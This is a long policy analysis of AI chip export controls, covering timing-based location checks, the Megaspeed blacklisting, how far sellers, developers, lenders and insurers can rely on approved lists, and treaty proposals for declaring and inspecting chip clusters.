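The method that has attracted most interest uses timing. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in hardware attestation, and measures how long the answer takes. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai could not answer a landmark in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes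 the chip look further away.

A smuggler could still extract the chip's secret key and have another machine in Singapore respond in its place. He could also switch the chip off or disconnect it from the internet. Officials would then know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip went. Timing is also too coarse near borders, since a few milliseconds of ordinary network delay could hide the difference between Hanoi and a city in southern China.

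*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared this method with alternatives such as inventory software and video inspections. It found that timing checks combined with physical inspections were the most robust and feasible option. Inspectors would follow up when a chip failed to respond or responded from the wrong place. The researchers described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and thought the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also thought the shortcomings had received too little attention in the debate.

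They recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip company has an incentive not to find smugglers among its customers. They also want a single organisation to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. An approved list of buildings would supply much of that record, and more than a list of companies does. For example, BIS lets G42 keep its chips at any address in the UAE, so a location check there could show only whether a chip had left the country.

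### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But the company's conduct supports Foster's account. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American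 auditors where the chips are.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, but they have passed one every year for decades.

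The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Instead of timing checks, Commerce could accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination. Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects that periodic inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could move things out before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one. Dugway's staff also prepared for visits they knew about. The quoted wording doesn't stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits, so whether companies get advance notice would depend on the rules Commerce writes.

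### Penalties

An operator who breaks American export rules can pay up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to an advisory on Mondaq. Officials don't have to prove that the violation was intentional. Criminal penalties reach $1 million and 20 years in prison, but prosecutors usually reserve them for serious and deliberate cases. A data-centre operator abroad also breaks the rules by knowingly buying chips that somebody else exported without the required licence.

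Suppose a dealer buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and can sell them in China at a $15 million profit. The maximum civil penalty is $60 million, so it will deter a dealer who thinks only about money if the chance of paying it is more than one in four. The threat of prison matters more, at least for people whom American courts can reach. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

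A foreign host with no American assets may never pay a fine, so BIS's stronger threat is to cut off its supply of chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to get restricted Nvidia chips to China, was not on any American approved list and didn't need to be. Until November 2026 a Singaporean company could buy advanced chips without a licence, as long as it had no parent company in China or another restricted country.

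The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. These dates come from a November 17, 2026 statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, as described in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that American and Singaporean officials inspected a site in June 2025 and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

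On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with immediate effect. By then Megaspeed was at the centre of a political scandal over its connections to Nvidia's chief executive. BIS has not publicly explained why it acted that month, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies are involved in diverting chips or will become involved. The rule does not state that any of them diverted a chip. BIS's regulations allow it to list a company because of such a risk, without proving a violation, if it has specific facts to support the belief. The investigation, the sales ban and the listing are matters of record, but the smuggling is still an allegation, and Megaspeed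 has denied wrongdoing.

The case shows the main practical difference between the two kinds of list. With a blacklist, the government had to gather evidence before it could stop sales, and meanwhile any seller unaware of the investigation could legally ship to Megaspeed. With an approved list, BIS could have refused to approve the company in 2024, or suspended it, until it answered the investigators' questions. That would have been quicker, but it would have done the same damage to an honest company that was wrongly suspected.

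Experts disagree about how much the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argued that it will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia processors. Foundries in Taiwan make most of them, and BIS left out "Footnote 4", a marking that extends an entry to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. BIS's controls on Singapore already require a licence for these chips too, and the listing means that officials will normally refuse it instead of judging each application on its merits. The article's reply seems right for Nvidia's best chips, but McGuire's objection has more force for weaker, foreign-made chips that the separate rule doesn't cover.

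## What those who rely on a list must still check

If a server maker sells 1,000 AI chips to a data-centre company on an approved list, and half of them turn up in Shenzhen a year later, the data-centre company is plainly in trouble. Whether the server maker is also in trouble depends on the legal effect of the listing.

### Three legal effects

A full safe harbour would clear the server maker as long as the buyer was on the list on the day of the sale. A rebuttable presumption would clear it unless somebody produced evidence that it should have known better, such as an email in which a salesman joked about where the chips were going. If listing were only a minimum requirement, the server maker would have had to choose a listed buyer and also do everything else the law required, so the listing alone would be no defence.

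A safe harbour gives a seller a reason to check only whether the buyer is on the list. That is cheap and predictable, which matters most to small firms without a compliance department. When the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, the trade group i2Coalition (2024) asked for clear safe harbours and for the right to rely on customers' own certifications about the AI models they were training. The request is reasonable where a company could learn little by looking further. But sellers often see things that a listing body doesn't. An engineer installing servers notices if half the racks are empty, but under a safe harbour his employer gains nothing by asking him. A safe harbour also makes listed companies attractive to smugglers, who could buy one and order chips without further checks.

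Under a presumption, the engineer's observation still matters because it could defeat the seller's defence. But a seller who might lose protection by learning something bad has a reason not to learn it, so the law has to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It also has to settle, usually after the damage is done, which warnings a sensible seller would have noticed.

Treating a listing as a minimum gives sellers the strongest reason to investigate, but it can waste the listing body's work. If every seller has to repeat the inspection, the list saves them no effort, and some will stop supplying smaller buyers.

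The choice matters less when the list is very good. Suppose that a further check costs $10,000 and catches half of the bad buyers, and that a seller with a minimum duty pays a $60 million penalty for each diverted shipment. The check is worth its cost if more than one listed buyer in 3,000 is bad. If only one in 10,000 is, a seller who thinks purely about money will skip the check under any of the three rules. (The figures are invented, and they assume that officials discover every diversion.)

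For the four main kinds of relying party, the rules would leave roughly these tasks.

| Relying party | Safe harbour | Presumption | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | Look up the buyer | Also follow up warning signs | Also investigate the buyer's customers |
| Developer choosing a host | Look up the host | Also read the assessor's report and act on known weaknesses | Also assess the host itself |
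| Business using a hosted model | Confirm which host the service uses | Also react to breach notices | Also investigate the host, or pay someone to |
| Lender or insurer | Keep proof of the listing | Also ask about investigations and incidents | Also examine the borrower's or policyholder's customers and security |

### What a chip seller has to know

A seller to a company on the UAE list must still follow American export rules on end uses and end users. The listing mostly spares the seller a licence application and the wait for a decision. Even that benefit may be modest, because Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS reviews most licence applications for unlisted buyers in the UAE under a presumption of approval.

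Many of the restrictions apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. This includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that the use exists or will happen. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school's blog, quotes the definition, which dates from 1996, and notes that American law on foreign bribery uses the same idea for companies that pay through agents. Officials can infer awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a seller can't protect itself by refusing to look at the evidence.

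In 2004 BIS proposed a different definition, based on what a reasonable person would have known. The proposal also included a safe harbour for exporters who followed a set procedure for dealing with warning signs. BIS never adopted it, so the old definition still applies.

BIS calls these warning signs "red flags". Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* quotes two that concern AI chips. One is that the seller can't determine where the customer or its parent company is headquartered. The other is that a data centre can't confirm it has the power, cooling or space for the servers it is buying.

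Suppose a company in Warsaw orders 2,000 H100s. They would fill 250 servers, each drawing up to about 10 kilowatts, so the order needs about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. The seller's engineer learns that the building has a supply of one megawatt, enough for fewer than 800 of the chips. The rest could be going to China, but the company may also have a second site, or a new substation due in the spring. The seller now has to ask, and to see evidence such as the contract with the electricity company. If it ships without asking, BIS could call that conscious disregard. If a manager tells the engineer to stop collecting power figures, that looks like wilful avoidance.

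BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its general guidance on customers, tells exporters to check first for red flags. Traditionally, a seller who found none could rely on what the customer said about most things. The November 2026 rule ended that for data centres abroad. Under a note to the rule, the seller is expected to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Holland & Knight call this an "affirmative obligation".

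The checks must cover whether Chinese or other restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. According to National Law Review, BIS included ownership so that companies couldn't escape "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. That presumption works against the relying party, whereas a listing would normally create one in its favour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that suppliers can't treat missing customer information as evidence that they don't need a licence.

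It is harder to know how far down the chain of customers to check. BIS treats a company as serving a client in Shanghai if it trains a model for that client or merely provides one, so the contracts that a data centre's customers have with their own clients matter too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, and that those customers may have to amend contracts with their own customers. The firm also finds it unclear whether separate restricted customers count together towards the limit of 758 H100s, so a cautious seller would add them up.

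The seller must also notify the recipient in writing if it ships without a licence. According to Legal 500, the seller must state that BIS authorisation is necessary if the chips will give restricted companies more than the permitted computing power, that the party making the change must obtain it, and that this party must follow BIS's customer guidance. The seller must keep a record of the notice. This makes it hard for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know the rule.

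A listed sale is a sale without a licence, so the notice should apply there as well. For 1,000 chips to Core42, a seller would now have to:

1. Confirm that Core42 and every end user are on the list, and that the entries haven't expired.
2. Obtain Core42's checks on its customers, including who owns and controls them.
3. Resolve any red flags, and keep the evidence.
4. Send the notice and keep a copy.

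This takes much more than looking up a name, but the seller's part mostly ends with delivery. Morrison Foerster explain that the test is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. If Core42 takes on a large Chinese customer six months later, Core42 needs the licence. The seller's notes will matter again when Core42 places its next order.

Like any duty to collect paperwork, the November rule has a weakness. A dishonest data centre can supply a convincing file about invented customers, and a seller who reads it carefully and finds nothing wrong probably lacks "knowledge". An honest but disorganised data centre may fail to produce a file and lose the sale. BIS could reduce the second problem by answering sellers' questions quickly, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce has instead been emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

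### Why a second agency decides again

FedRAMP, which covers the American government's use of cloud services, comes closer to a rebuttable presumption. If a storage service has already been approved for the Department of Agriculture, the Department of Labor must presume that the service's security package is adequate, but it must still issue its own authorisation. An agency's head can also find a "demonstrable need" for security beyond what the first authorisation covers, and the agency remains responsible under federal law for the systems it uses.

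The Department of Labor can presume that the evidence is adequate, but it must still decide for itself whether to use the service. Its data may be more sensitive than the Department of Agriculture's, and it controls part of the security. Labor's staff decide who has an account and which files are public, and an assessor who examined the service for Agriculture never saw those settings.

A named official who signs for the Department of Labor also has a reason to read the report. If one signature covered every agency, later agencies would have little incentive to notice that the service no longer matched its description. Separate signatures duplicate some paperwork, and the presumption doesn't help if the original assessor missed something, because every agency will then rely on the same mistake.

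A developer choosing a host can rely on a list's assessment report instead of testing the host's security again, but it still has to decide what losses it can tolerate. A developer of a small open-weight model can accept a report that shows mediocre protection against theft, since anyone can download the weights. A developer whose weights cost $1 billion to produce might reject a host with the same report. Both also have to check their own security, such as which of their employees can log in to the host's machines.

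### Payment cards and Heartland

Card companies hold shops that take card payments to a stricter standard, requiring them by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop can pay another firm to process its payments, but it must investigate the firm before hiring it, have a written agreement, and check the firm's compliance status at least once a year. It must also record which of the standard's requirements the firm handles and which the shop handles. Visa publishes a registry of service providers that have shown compliance, but using one of them doesn't make the shop compliant.

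Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest American processors, was on Visa's list, and an assessor had found it compliant in April 2008. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed that intruders had put software on its network that copied card details as they passed through. Prosecutors later estimated that the thieves had taken more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies.

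Visa removed Heartland from the list in March 2009 and restored it about two months later, after a new assessment. Heartland kept processing payments in the meantime, so the removal did little to protect anyone, although it embarrassed Heartland and gave its competitors an argument to use with customers.

Heartland's certificate from an earlier assessment wasn't enough to protect it from Visa's fines. Visa offered a safe harbour only if an investigation after the breach found that the company had been fully compliant when it happened. A Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Investigators who know how a thief got in can usually find a requirement that somebody neglected, so almost no company could expect to use the safe harbour.

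Heartland's chief executive complained that the assessors' work had been of no value to the company. The complaint was self-serving but not absurd, since a company that pays for an annual assessment wants it to have some value over the following year. But Visa's position is more justified than it first seems, because a certificate that guaranteed immunity would have encouraged companies to relax once the assessor left.

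The shops had picked a listed processor and had no practical way of finding malicious software inside its network. Checking the registry every year would not have alerted them before March 2009, two months after the breach became public. A developer that relies on a listed host has the same problem, so its contract should oblige the host to report a suspected breach within hours and should let the developer remove its weights at once.

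### Buying synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order for ordinary biology research, but a criminal could order pieces of a dangerous virus. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that put pressure on these companies through their customers. Researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screened orders for dangerous sequences, checked who was buying and reported suspicious requests.

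There was no official list. A provider could declare on its website, or when a customer asked, that it followed the framework, and in effect the researcher only had to find that declaration. The requirement was easy to meet and gave honest providers a commercial reason to screen, since much of their business comes from federally funded laboratories. It didn't directly constrain buyers with private money, who could go to a provider that didn't screen.

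A declaration also doesn't show that a provider's screening works. In 2023 researchers at MIT used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of the 38 providers they ordered from sent the fragments. The experiment predates the framework, so it isn't evidence that the framework failed, but it does show how little a buyer could learn from a company's general assurance that it screens its orders.

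The purchasing requirement was to apply from April 26, 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and add ways to enforce it. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the White House also called for enforcement in place of voluntary declarations. The August deadline passed without a new version, and there was still none in early 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department regulate the providers themselves.

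Under the 2024 framework, providers were due to move to a stricter test in October 2026, screening sequences of at least 50 units instead of 200, a change that makes it harder to order a virus in small pieces. Because the framework was awaiting replacement, laboratory managers had no firm standard for judging a provider.

A government could do the same for AI by requiring its agencies and grant recipients to use listed hosts. This would be quick, because it needs only a contract clause. It would reach universities and government suppliers, most of whom are not the customers officials worry about, but it could still improve security at the hosts they share with others. The clause would need to refer to a standard that stays in force.

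### Businesses, lenders and insurers

A hospital that uses an AI system is too far from the data centre to inspect it. If the host is on a competently run list, it seems fair to presume that the building and network are secure. Requiring the hospital to send its own inspector would cost a lot and produce a worse inspection. The hospital should still find out who the host is, because the software company that sells the system may rent from a cloud company that rents from somebody else. It also has to check what nobody else can, such as which patient records its staff type in and whether the model gives acceptable answers in its clinics. A listing for chip exports is not evidence about any of these things.

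Lenders have a different problem, since a loan can outlast a listing. A bank that lends G42 money for five years against its chips has to consider that G42's entry expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts. If G42 stops paying, the bank may want to seize the chips. Because the bank isn't on the UAE list, it would presumably need either a licence to take them over or a listed company to buy them. The list is short, so there would be few buyers and the price would probably be poor.

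Katten advise lenders to include export controls in their checks before lending, and suggest stronger promises from borrowers about their customers, with a breach counting as a default. Data centres should forbid restricted customers and resale in their contracts, and keep the right to audit, suspend and terminate. Lenders can insist on these terms even where the law doesn't require them, so they are a useful second check. They may also know the customers better than BIS does, because the customers' rent repays the loan.

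An insurer could give listed hosts a discount, but its policy would probably require them to stay compliant. A host could then hold a valid certificate and still have to argue about the state of one server on the day of the theft, as Heartland did. Heartland's insurers paid it about $30 million, and in 2018 two of them sued the assessor to get the money back.

### If the certifier got it wrong

A long fight over a certifier's liability concerned breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved for implants. As many as 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system from 1997, which let PIP put the European safety mark on its products. TÜV's auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before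 they came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

By then PIP was bankrupt, so the women sought compensation from TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the industrial silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV maintained that its job was to examine the quality system and that PIP had deceived it as well.

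In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that medical-device law gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or read the company's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a product might not comply had to take all necessary steps to do its job. The court left it to national law whether a certifier that failed to do so had to compensate patients. A few months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because she hadn't shown that TÜV had received such evidence.

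Other rulings were less favourable to TÜV. In 2020 the same German court, in a case brought by a health insurer, held that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients for neglecting its duties, and sent the case back for another hearing. In France, the highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021. More than ten years after the discovery, women with the same implants could therefore have different prospects depending on where they sued.

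An AI developer whose weights leak from a certified host could be unsure whether the assessor is liable to it, because the host usually hires and pays the assessor and the developer has no contract with it. A listing body could remove much of the doubt by requiring assessors to accept liability to named relying parties, up to a fixed amount. Assessors would then charge more and inspect more carefully. Some would refuse to assess hosts with very valuable weights, which would be useful information. European law has addressed one cause of poor certification of medical devices by requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

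Suing the government for a bad listing is harder. American law generally protects federal agencies from claims over decisions that involve judgement or policy. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine argued that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the regulations required. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific instruction. A listing body that must see a penetration test before it approves a host could face a similar claim if it approved one without seeing the test. BIS weighs an applicant's "track record" against national security, which is a matter of judgement, so its decisions leave little basis for a lawsuit.

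## Recognition between countries and treaty proposals

Suppose the Spanish government starts its own list of approved hosts, inspects the Madrid hall and adds the small cloud firm to the list. A French ministry, a Japanese ministry and an American chip seller might all want to rely on that inspection. Each would still have to follow its own government's rules, and the three governments' rules have different aims.

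### Three cloud schemes

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services. Most of the qualification's requirements concern ordinary security, as FedRAMP's do in the United States. Version 3.2, released in 2022, added requirements to protect data from foreign law. French officials worry most about American laws such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Paris. ANSSI therefore also considers who owns the provider.

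Under version 3.2, a single shareholder from outside the EU can hold at most 24 percent of a provider, and all such shareholders together at most 39 percent. These limits are tighter than those described by Scalingo, a French hosting company, which says the version excludes providers that are based outside Europe or majority-owned there. In a draft of version 3.2, ANSSI (2021) also required providers to list the remaining risk that foreign laws could be used to collect customers' data without their consent.

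According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), French state bodies with particularly sensitive data must use services that keep out non-EU authorities, which in practice means SecNumCloud services. A decree of April 2026 made this enforceable for certain data, as LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* notes. (LSTI is a firm that evaluates providers for the scheme.)

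Japan's list, ISMAP, is open to foreign providers. It began in June 2020 and had 77 services five years later, according to TIMEWELL's *ISMAP LIU*. Japanese ministries generally have to buy cloud services from the list (Washinmura, 2026). An approved auditing firm checks the provider's security controls, but ISMAP doesn't require data to stay in Japan. Microsoft's ISMAP entry lists two regions in Japan and 40 elsewhere.

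TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that sells AI tools, warns that customers wrongly assume "registered" means "in Japan". A provider has to tell customers which countries may hold their data and assess the risk that foreign law will apply to it. The ministry then decides whether to accept that risk. In another column, TIMEWELL (2026) points out a gap that matters more for AI. If a listed service sends a ministry's text to a model run by another company, such as OpenAI, there is no clear public guidance on who is responsible for that text.

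The European Union has spent years trying to agree on one approach for its 27 members. Its cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services, and France wanted the top level to include ownership rules like its own. Several other governments and American cloud companies objected, and the 2024 draft dropped those rules. The European Commission still hadn't adopted the scheme in January 2026, when it proposed to rewrite the law the scheme is based on.

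On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance. According to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*, the levels would take account of who controls a service and how exposed it is to foreign law. The European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, adds that member states would assess their own risks and public buyers would share a procurement framework. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* mentions a level 3 clause for recognising non-EU providers and predicts that American companies will lobby over how the law defines the levels.

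Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before any of this becomes law. That usually takes more than a year, so it was almost certainly still a proposal at the end of 2026, and no provider could yet apply for a level.

### One provider and two sets of rules

S3NS, a French subsidiary of the defence and technology group Thales, works in partnership with Google Cloud. StorageNewsletter's *S3NS Received SecNumCloud Qualification for PREMI3NS Trusted Cloud* reports that its main service has the SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification. To keep it, S3NS must operate the service under European law and pass an audit every year and a full review every three years, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*.

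Suppose S3NS orders 1,000 H100s for a new data centre in Malaysia, to serve French companies there. Under the November 2026 rule, the chip seller would need a licence, because S3NS has neither an American headquarters nor an American parent. If Thales sold S3NS to Google, the chip seller would only need to send monthly reports, but S3NS would lose its French qualification, because no company with an American parent can stay under the 24 percent limit.

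The order is still possible, because the seller can apply for a licence. A large group can also use two companies, one for each set of rules. Scalingo reports that version 3.2 led to more alliances between French and American firms, and S3NS is one such alliance. But separate companies need separate machines and staff, which the small firm in Madrid could hardly afford.

In France itself, S3NS can receive the chips without a licence, but the seller is expected to find out how S3NS checks its customers and who owns them. S3NS could describe its checks without revealing much. If the seller wanted names, S3NS would be giving an American company a list of sensitive French customers, which US authorities could then demand. S3NS could ask its customers for consent, but a defence contractor might well refuse.

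French qualification also protects only against demands for data. S3NS depends on American chips and Google's technology, and the US government could restrict either.

### Accepting a certificate, an inspector or a list

Governments could reduce this duplication by relying on each other's work, and they can do so to different degrees.

A government that accepts a foreign certificate treats it as if its own certifier had issued it. This requires that the two standards have similar requirements, that the certificate cover the same machines, and that the issuing country report suspensions quickly. The United States, France and Japan already accept each other's certificates for security products such as firewalls, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Since 2014, however, its members have generally had to recognise each other's certificates only up to a fairly basic level of testing.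 An AI agreement might similarly have countries accept each other's SL2 certificates but not their SL4 certificates.

Even accepting the evidence behind a certificate can be difficult. BSA, a software trade group, complained in 2022 that companies had planned their ISMAP audits assuming they could reuse evidence from other certifications, but had to spend many hours preparing it again.

When the standards differ, a government can accept foreign inspections instead. Spanish inspectors would check the Madrid hall against American criteria, and American officials would read the report and decide whether to approve the hall. The inspectors must be competent and independent of the host, Spanish law must let them share the full report, and the Americans should be able to watch some inspections or make their own. The United States and the EU signed such an agreement for drug factories in 1998, but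 the FDA didn't finish assessing the inspectorates of all the member states until 2019. Even so, this is probably the most practical form of recognition for AI hosts, since countries don't have to agree on a common standard first.

Accepting another country's list is the strongest form of recognition, because the other government then decides which providers are added or removed. The two governments need to share a purpose, agree on which customers are dangerous, and have a way to object to an entry. The United States and the EU have recognised each other's lists of trusted traders since 2012, but customs officers can still open any container, which limits the damage from a wrongly approved trader. If a chip list included a wrongly approved provider, thousands of chips could reach a smuggler.

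BIS would get little from accepting France's list of SecNumCloud providers. The list is supposed to show that American authorities can't reach the data, which doesn't help BIS find out who is using the chips.

### How the middle tier responded

One powerful country can also sort all the others into tiers itself. The United States did this in January 2025, when it exempted companies based in 18 favoured countries and set quotas for most of the rest. Ten EU members were among the 18. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle tier, although all 27 belong to a single market.

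On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Poland, which was chairing meetings of EU ministers at the time, also protested, and Swiss officials raised the matter with Washington. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in the middle tier were worried about their supply of American technology and might turn to China. Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling to those customers.

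Some governments bargained for better terms. The UAE got the best ones, through the May 2025 agreement that led to its own list. Malaysia's response was less consistent. That same month, a deputy minister announced a project using Huawei AI chips, and her ministry withdrew the statement a day later. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips, the kind of control the US government wanted. BIS still required licences for Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026. It may have had good reason to think the permits weren't enough, but other governments could conclude that cooperation brings little reward.

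One reason BIS gave for dropping the rule in May 2025 was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It's hard to tell how much the complaints mattered, because Nvidia and other American companies had also campaigned against the rule. The tiers had lasted only four months and ended after a change of president. A government that adopted an American list as its own would have to expect similar changes and would have no say in them.

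### Treaties for declared clusters

Several researchers have proposed treaties under which governments would have to declare their large chip clusters to an international body and let inspectors in. The register of declared sites would work as a worldwide approved list of buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds numerical limits in four: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Some set limits in calculations per second, which the table converts to H100s.

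| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans clusters above | Monitors or licenses clusters above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | No limit if monitored | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> calculations | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> calculations | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

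Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, because they think it would probably lead to human extinction. Their proposed treaty would therefore ban some training outright, including runs the size of DeepSeek's V3. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

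They chose 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, because few individuals own that many and because a smaller cluster is of little use for banned training. They estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. BIS's threshold for remote access is 47 times higher.

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips, but owners with fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move them into a monitored facility and use them remotely.

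Inspectors would have continuing access to every declared site. They could also use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

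If a country suspected that another had an undeclared site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The other country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would come from a list approved by both countries. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. A country found in violation could face sanctions or have to give up chips. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage, seize or bomb the site.

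A weakness of Scher and colleagues' draft is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, though no country has ever requested one. Under the draft, the two powers would keep gathering their own intelligence, so a refusal would at least look suspicious.

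### Hidden clusters

A government could sign the treaty and hide some of its chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in less than two and a half days, by the method that Scher and colleagues use for 16 H100s.

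Satellites can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on many ordinary buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide.

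The main reply is to track chips instead of buildings. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are known. They think most of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million untraced, enough for 200 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips.

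Scher and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers. A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and researchers, and the treaty would offer asylum to anyone who reported such a site. This would work fairly well for a large site with hundreds of staff, but less well for a small one on a military base.

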